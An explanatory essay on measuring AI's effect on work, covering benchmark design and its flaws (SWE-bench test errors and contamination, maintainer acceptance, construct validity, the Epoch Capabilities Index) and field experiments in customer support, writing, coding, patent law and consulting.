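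Deaton and Cartwright think trials are especially useful when people start from different beliefs, because a trial requires so few assumptions. That is a strong reason to run trials of AI, since economists and AI researchers often don't trust each other's models. But the lack of assumptions also makes the result hard to apply elsewhere, and they warn that "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". They treat the effect of scaling up as a separate problem. A trial that gives AI to fifty workers can't show what happens to prices and wages when every competing firm has it.

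The difficulty is greatest when the tool itself is changing. Leamer described a farmer who puts a single dose of fertilizer on some plots and none on the rest. The farmer learns that this dose raises yields, but not what a double dose would do. If yields rose in a straight line, farmers could profitably use unlimited amounts whenever fertilizer was cheap. Leamer thought farmers already knew that yields would not keep rising this way, because "Plants don't grow in fertilizer alone". They could not have learned this by comparing plots that received one dose with plots that received none.

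A trial of an AI tool compares work without AI to work with one particular model. A better model might help in proportion to its abilities, only slightly more if most of the remaining time goes to meetings and approvals, or far more if it is reliable enough that workers can stop checking its answers. The trial's results are equally consistent with all three possibilities, and many published trials tested models that are now outdated.

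To forecast the effect of a better model, an economist needs a theory of how AI's abilities change work and an estimate of how capable the next model will be. Trials of several generations of models can help with the theory, but they can't provide the estimate. The long record of benchmark scores is one of the few places to look for it.

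## What a benchmark score measures

The researchers who built SWE-bench Verified searched 12 Python projects for bug reports that someone had already fixed. They kept only fixes that came with new or revised automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. A model then attempts each repair:

1. It receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change known as a patch.
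2. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed before the human repair and passed after it, which shows whether the bug is gone. The other set passed all along, which shows whether the patch broke something else.
3. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. There is no partial credit.

Most of the repairs are small. According to Brand and Denain, reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Nearly half of the repairs come from the web framework Django. So a model that scores 70% can make 70% of a set of mostly small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code. It may be much better or worse at designing a new system or working out what a customer wants.

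The score also depends on the software that lets the model open files and run commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one such set-up and 70.2% with another. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, upgraded its own set-up for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

### Why scores flatten near the top

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the tasks are too hard, climb quickly once some tasks come within reach, and level off when few are left to solve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the curve with this formula:

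expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, which gives roughly these scores:

| Model's ability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
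|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 4% | 25% | 72% | 96% | 99% |

Improving from 140 to 150 raises a model's score by 47 percentage points, but an equal improvement from 160 to 170 raises it by only about 4. On a 500-task test, the chance selection of tasks can move a score of 96% by nearly 2 points either way, so a real improvement is hard to distinguish from chance when scores are near the top or near zero.

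A flattening score is weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Models might have been improving more slowly, but they might also have been running out of tasks they could fairly be expected to solve.

Saturation still shows that models can do the tasks in the benchmark. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by themselves. That is true only if the tests are sound and the models have not seen the answers.

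### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unclear and unfair tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for two reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One problem was that many of the remaining tasks were still unfair. OpenAI picked out 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct repair would fail if it used a different name. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the report described only one.

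OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test questions or answers during training. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID number.

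This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. A rough calculation suggests that it may have mattered. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. But in April 2026 a co-creator of the original SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%, which would require solving about 50 of the flawed tasks. The model may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, or the tasks may have been less unfair than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

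OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass, so not all the flaws lowered scores.

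Faulty tasks distort scores more than comparisons between models, because every model faces the same tasks. When Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Contamination could distort comparisons more, because one company may have trained on the answers more heavily than another.

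### Would anyone use the code?

Even a patch that passes fair tests may be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or causes a problem the tests don't cover. In a study published in March, METR (2026) measured how often this happens.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 tasks, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Most had passed the benchmark's tests, but 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, to check whether the tests were rejecting valid work. It found a valid patch for only one of those tasks, so its main results count every patch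 that failed the tests as rejected.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR needed to know how often they would reject good work. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a score of 100% meant that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones.

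If 60 of a model's 100 patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 25, the unadjusted gap is 35 points. Adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency raises the acceptance rate to 25 ÷ 0.68, or about 37%, and shrinks the gap to 23 points. These made-up figures are close to METR's averages of 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

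With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. In the example, the gap would then be between 15 and 29 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than METR's figures suggest, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

Reviewers rejected some patches over style, and others because they broke something else or failed to fix the bug. METR got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

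For forecasting, whether the gap between test scores and human acceptance is growing matters more than its size. If acceptance rises as fast as test scores, the scores overstate what AI can do today but still give the right rate of progress. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the gap was shrinking. METR considers this only weak evidence that real usefulness is improving more slowly than test scores. It was much more confident about the size of the gap. A rough conversion into time horizons gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

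METR says the study does not reveal a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, and it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by the end of 2026, so the 24-point gap may not apply to its successors.

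### The construct-validity objection

Even with repaired tests and human reviewers, fixing bugs may not be a good measure of the ability to do a software engineer's job. Construct validity is social scientists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* gives the example of racing someone at sudoku to find out who is smarter, which could be a fair race but still a poor measure of intelligence.

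The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that people misread AI benchmarks. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from progress in applications, the products that people use. They think benchmarks are useful for measuring progress in methods. In their view, people have mistaken benchmarks for measures of progress in applications, and so have expected economic transformation too soon.

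Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers, but they think this reveals remarkably little about whether it could practice law. The exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the subject, which language models have plenty of, and too little on practical skills that are hard to test in a standardized way. This probably matters less for human candidates, because someone who has learned that much law can usually also talk to a client or notice that a document is missing, while a model with the same knowledge may lack those skills.

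They also emphasize reliability. An AI agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten can clearly book flights, but few people would let it do so unsupervised. A benchmark that reports only the average success rate can hide this problem. They coauthored a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

The objection applies to many benchmarks. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of 445 benchmarks, found that about half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear and agreed definition, and that only half gave reasons to think they measured what they were supposed to.

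Poor construct validity can make AI look better or worse than it is. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can easily train models on the kinds of task benchmarks favor, which may inflate scores, but that benchmarks also tend to use short tasks and small budgets. An agent with more time and money might do far better. An agent may also fail a benchmark task for a trivial reason, such as a website that asks it to prove it is human. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a more open-ended test, in which a researcher at Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

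People who expect much faster change accept part of the argument. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors, describes a scenario where AI matches top human experts at virtually everything as early as 2027. In November 2025 they published an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years and agreed that there was an important gap between scores and real-world usefulness.

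They disagreed about the size of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that superhuman performance on SWE-bench would not mean AI could start to replace software engineers, and they expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought some benchmarks were important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. Both sides had predicted saturation, so the 93.9% score on SWE-bench Verified five months later gave neither much reason to change its view.

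Some people who build benchmarks have also been surprised by how little high scores changed. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, engineer Tom Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected much bigger effects on the economy and society from AI that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. His colleague Greg Burnham replies that people expected too much. He says a model that does well on GPQA can answer other self-contained science questions of the same kind, but the test could never show how much that would help a working scientist. Slow adoption by firms could also explain the small effects, even if the scores measured ability accurately.

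### Different tests, similar rankings

The main reply to the construct-validity objection is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was almost as high for pairs from different fields, such as math and coding, as for pairs from the same field (0.68 versus 0.79).

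Scores on different benchmarks may agree this much because the benchmarks all partly measure some general ability. Similarly, people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. This much agreement would be surprising if each score mainly reflected leaked answers or the quirks of a particular test.

However, the correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Almost any test would rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so scores on two tests that cover those years will correlate strongly even if the tests measure quite different skills. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

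The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. This also helps with saturation, because harder tests can take over when easier ones stop being informative. Epoch AI calculates it in four steps:

1. It collects scores from 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and adjusts them so that random guessing counts as zero. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch AI treats the highest score a model could fairly get as 100%.
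2. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, that each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, and that the S-curve formula connects them.
3. It finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain the scores, with a margin of error for each.
4. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the freezing point of water on a thermometer.

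Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 50%, so by the formula B is 10 points above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and a newer model, C, scores 50%, so C is 10 points above B and 20 points above A. Epoch AI makes these comparisons for hundreds of models at once, and also estimates the slopes.

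Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They used it to predict METR's time horizons for models they had set aside, and it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model. This supports the idea that a combination can be informative even when one of its parts is not. But time horizons also come from test tasks, so the comparison does not show that the index predicts usefulness at work.

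Combining benchmarks into an index can reduce errors that differ from one test to the next, such as a wrong answer key, but it can't remove errors the tests share. If nearly all the benchmarks favor clearly specified tasks, the index will too, and adding more of the same kind will not help. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate the models' ability.

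A single number also leaves out differences between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. Models score high on a second, much weaker factor if they are good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced math. Epoch AI calls this factor "Claudiness" because the models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

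Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, in which case a rising index is a reason to expect progress even on work that no benchmark covers. Or many separate abilities may improve together because AI companies spend money on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation, progress on other work would depend on whether companies chose to train for it. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally good at math.

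A benchmark of an unusual skill that no company had trained for could help settle this, if its scores rose along with all the others. But researchers outside the companies don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual.

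## Experiments that found gains in customer support, writing and coding

Economists' first estimates of how AI affects work came mostly from a few studies from 2023 and 2024, all of which found gains, whether in customer support, writing or programming. The tools they tested ran on models that are now long out of date, so the results are best read as a history of early AI at work.

### A staged rollout in customer support

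In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most work in the Philippines and use online chat to answer technical questions from small-business owners in the United States. An AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3 reads the chat and suggests replies, which the worker can use, edit or ignore. Its developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best workers.

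During the study, the company gave the tool to 1,636 agents in stages, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to take a three-hour course from one of only two trainers, so people on the same team got access at different times. Their managers decided who went first, so this was not a randomized trial.

The main measure was the number of customer problems an agent solved per hour. Agents with the tool solved 2.5, and agents who never got it solved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the first group already solved 2.0 an hour before getting the tool, so much of the difference was selection bias. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, adjusted for each agent's growing experience, and estimated that the tool added 0.30 problems an hour, a gain of 15% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 19%).

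Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average agents got faster without doing worse work.

To check whether managers had favored agents who were already improving, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first person on the agent's team got the tool. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. This is evidence that favoritism doesn't explain the gain, but it also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

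The company had run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared its AI users with all other agents who lacked the tool. The results were similar, but this comparison lost most of the benefit of randomization.

### Large gains for novices, little for experts

Few agents had a gain close to the 15% average. The weakest fifth, judged by their earlier performance, solved 36% more problems per hour. The strongest fifth had no significant gain, solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. Gains were also largest for agents in their first month, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents with AI did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

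This is probably because the tool had learned from the best agents and passed their habits to the others. The best agents mostly got their own advice back, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Another possibility is that some "weak" agents had just had a few bad months and would have recovered without help. If so, the "strong" agents should have slipped back at the same time, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no strong evidence that they did.

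### A writing experiment

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, ran a randomized experiment. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same hassle. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

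People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task, and people with access to it took 11 minutes, or about 40%, less. A rough calculation from the sample size gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 14 minutes for the difference. Grades rose by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations, which would move an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the people without ChatGPT.

Once again the weakest gained most. People with low grades on the first task got better grades and saved time, while people with high grades only saved time. This may be because most participants let ChatGPT do the writing. A third of those with access said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they spent only about three minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and Noy and Zhang found that users' grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. If nearly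 everyone hands in the same tool's writing, the gap in grades between good and bad writers shrinks. In this respect the experiment resembled a benchmark of ChatGPT's writing.

The tasks also suited ChatGPT. They called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not require participants to know a particular company's products or get every fact right. Noy and Zhang expected the gains in real jobs to be somewhat smaller.

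### Experiments with GitHub Copilot

In the best-known early experiment on programmers, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Some were given GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and they took 55.8% less time than those without it. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), 95 people took part, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The 2025 review also describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, where developers with Copilot finished tasks about 42% faster.

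Cui, Demirer and colleagues tested Copilot on a much larger scale in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and another large company. The trials randomly gave some developers access to Copilot for their normal work. Each trial was too noisy to be informative by itself, but in the combined data, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the project. Less experienced developers gained more.

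Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, cite other randomized trials in developers' normal work that found no significant change in pull requests. Alenezi (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in software engineering practice, education and jobs, and concluded that the evidence conflicts on whether AI raises or lowers productivity.

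### Why the numbers are hard to compare

| Study | Work | Measure | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Real job | Problems solved per hour | 15% more | About 12% to 19% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short assigned tasks | Time per task | 40% less | Roughly 30% to 50% |
| Peng and colleagues | One assigned task | Time to finish | 55.8% less | 21% to 89% |
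| Cui and colleagues | Real jobs | Pull requests per week | 26% more | About 6% to 46% |

Two of these results are cuts in time and two are increases in output. Taking 40% less time means doing 67% more work per hour, and taking 55.8% less time means doing 126% more. On that measure, the interval for the coding task runs from a gain of 27% to one of about 800%, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

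Even in the same units, the gain on an assigned task can differ from the gain on a whole job. Peng and colleagues timed people only while they were writing a program, but a working developer also goes to meetings, reads other people's code and waits for reviews. If writing code takes up 30% of a developer's week and Copilot cuts that part by 55.8%, the same week's work takes about 17% less time, which allows about 20% more output. A 126% gain on the task and a 26% gain on the job could therefore both be right.

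AI can also help people work faster, do better work, or both, and a study that measures only one can miss the benefit. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently, so a study that only graded the work would have found little difference.

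### How output counts can mislead

Counts of pull requests have a more serious problem, because developers decide how to divide up their work. Imagine a developer who delivers 20 new features in three months and submits each one as a single pull request. The next quarter, with an AI tool, the developer again delivers 20 features. This time three of them arrive in two parts each, because AI makes it easy to submit a piece as soon as it is ready, and two more pull requests fix mistakes in code the AI wrote:

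| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Features delivered | 20 | 20 |
| Pull requests for those features | 20 | 23 |
| Pull requests that fix AI mistakes | 0 | 2 |
| Total pull requests | 20 | 25 |

The count has risen by 25%, but the software's users have gained nothing. The count can also understate a gain. If AI lets the developer take on bigger features and submit each one whole, the count could stay at 20 while the amount of useful work doubles.

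Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the tool itself may change how much work goes into each pull request. The trials by Cui and colleagues are good evidence that Copilot caused more pull requests, but the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much more software the companies got.

Problems solved per hour is harder to inflate than a count of pull requests, because customers decide how many problems to bring and an agent can't easily turn one question into two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also check that customers were as satisfied as before, whereas the quality of a pull request is harder to check.

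### What newer studies add

Studies from 2026 also find gains, but they make the benefits for novices less certain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company rolled out two AI coding agents, Claude Code and a new version of Copilot. Engineers who adopted them completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted all four months.

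The 24% gain is close to the earlier 26%, but it is a gain over weaker AI rather than over no AI, because Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the new tools, which leaves more room for selection bias than a randomized trial. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that a completed pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

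In customer support, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba. The weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth. If the suggestions are good, this difference alone would help weaker agents more. It can't fully explain the results of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, though, because they found that strong and weak agents followed suggestions about equally often.

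None of this shows whether novices become better at their jobs or just do better while the tool is on. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Chance gave 90 of them an AI drafting assistant for three months, while the other 43 went without. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes three tests:

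1. After about 10 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention. Only the AI group could use the assistant.
2. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention.
3. They then corrected a draft full of errors, and this time nobody could use AI.

Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant. Consistent with the earlier studies, the AI group's drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in the first test and 0.38 higher in the second, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors.

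In the third test, by contrast, senior lawyers who had spent three months with AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors had more strong results and also more weak ones. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers quoted in Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026).

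The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Autor (2025) planned for up to 350 participants in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, but only 91 lawyers finished the third test. Only 24 of them were juniors, including seven in the group without AI. A simple comparison of the other 17 juniors with those seven has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. Google also made the tool, paid for the study and employs Autor's six coauthors.

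Earlier evidence from customer support was more encouraging. The AI tool there sometimes broke down, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents worked without it. Agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before it arrived, but only if they had usually followed its suggestions. Breakdowns were rare, so this estimate is imprecise too. It also measures speed on familiar questions, while the lawyers had to find mistakes in someone else's work. People may learn the first skill from AI more easily than the second.

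## The consulting experiment and the jagged frontier

In the early studies of support agents, writers and programmers, AI usually helped people and at worst made little difference. An experiment in May and June 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, deliberately included a task on which the AI was likely to mislead its users. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 made consultants much better at developing a new product but worse at solving a business problem.

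### What the consultants did

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants at their level. They were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and their performance counted toward their annual bonuses. Three of the nine researchers worked for BCG, which also collected the data.

Consultants were randomly assigned to the product task (385 people) or the business case (373). Within each task, they were randomly divided into three groups: no AI, GPT-4, and GPT-4 plus about 30 minutes of training in how to use it. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, as a measure of skill.

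In the product task, consultants had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about developing a new shoe. They had to think of at least ten ideas for a neglected market, pick the best, divide customers into segments, and write slogans, a press release and a memo to inspire employees. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews supported a different brand from the one the spreadsheet suggested. BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong.

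| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product task: average grade (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product task: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: grade for clear, persuasive writing (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

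### Large gains on the product task

On average across the two groups with GPT-4, consultants completed 12.2% more questions and took 25.1% less time to reach the last one. That time saving is equivalent to about 34% more work per hour. The time limit probably hid part of the difference, since many people without AI seem to have run out of time.

Their grades were about 32% higher. People often quote a gain of 40%, which comes from an earlier draft by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) that used two graders per answer instead of three. The gain varies a good deal with who does the grading and what they judge:

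| Graders | What they judged | Average gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | All 18 answers | 32% |
| Design students with footwear experience | All 18 answers | 37% |
| GPT-4 | All 18 answers | 18% |
| Design students with footwear experience | Creativity of each shoe idea by itself | 13% |

A percentage gain in grades also depends on where the scale starts. If the business students had graded from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same improvement would have been 41%. The direction of the effect is well established, but neither 32% nor 40% measures the gain in the value of the work.

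As in the earlier studies, weaker performers seem to have gained the most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports improvements of 31% for the bottom half of consultants and 11% for the top half. But these figures compare consultants' grades with their own grades on the first task, so part of the bottom half's gain is probably recovery from a bad start.

According to BCG, people got the best grades on the product task when they didn't change GPT-4's answers. Their answers tended to rank lower the further they were from its draft. But the ideas of people who had GPT-4 were 41% less diverse as a group.

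### Persuasive answers to the business case

On the business case, 65% of consultants with GPT-4 were right, compared with 84% of those without it. The gap is 19 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 28 points. The published abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%, the figure BCG gives. The share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 16% to 35%.

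GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the important information in the interviews. Many consultants accepted its conclusion, and some told BCG they found its reasons very convincing. BCG points out that GPT-4 produced these reasons after making its recommendation. The reasons had not led it to its answer, so their persuasiveness was poor evidence that the answer was right.

Consultants who used AI also wrote more persuasive memos, even when they recommended the wrong brand. Graders who did not know the correct answer gave wrong memos written with GPT-4 roughly 7 out of 10, while correct memos written without it averaged about 6. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong advice.

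Training did not help. BCG showed the trained group an example of GPT-4 failing at this kind of reasoning and warned them not to rely on it heavily, but only 60% of them got the case right, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 but no training. BCG suggests that the training made people overconfident. It may also have encouraged copying, as it did on the product task, where copying improved results. But a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if training made no difference, so the evidence that training hurt performance is fairly weak.

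### What makes a frontier jagged

Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the frontier by AI's effect on the people who use it:

effect of AI on a task = average result with AI − average result without AI

A task is inside the frontier if using AI improves people's performance on it and outside if using AI makes their performance worse. The frontier is jagged if tasks that seem about equally hard to people fall on both sides of it. A single assignment can contain both kinds of task. In the Kleding case, GPT-4 helped people write the memo but hurt their analysis.

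Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, apply the word "jagged" to models by themselves. They call a model jagged if it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. A model can be jagged in this sense without harming users who know when to ignore it.

Jaggedness is different from low average ability and from unreliability. Imagine four tasks that people find equally hard, and three models that get the following shares of their attempts right:

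| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unreliable | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Jagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The unreliable and jagged models would get the same score on a benchmark made up of these tasks, but someone using the unreliable model would have to check every answer. With the jagged model, they could hand over A, B and C without checking anything and do D themselves, but only if they knew that D was the task the model gets wrong.

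A user's poor judgment can make an otherwise harmless weakness in an AI model damaging. Consultants with GPT-4 were free to ignore it and solve the Kleding case themselves, as 84% of the group without AI did. About two-thirds of those with GPT-4 still got the right answer. The 19-point drop therefore reflects both GPT-4's mistake and people's willingness to follow it.

### Why users can't see the boundary

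People usually judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for a person, which is a poor guide to how well AI will do it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that language models have abilities nobody deliberately built in, that developers offer little guidance on how to use the models, and that the models' mistakes look plausible. New models also change which tasks AI can do well. And in many jobs, people don't find out that they were wrong. For example, a client who invests in one brand may never learn that another would have grown faster.

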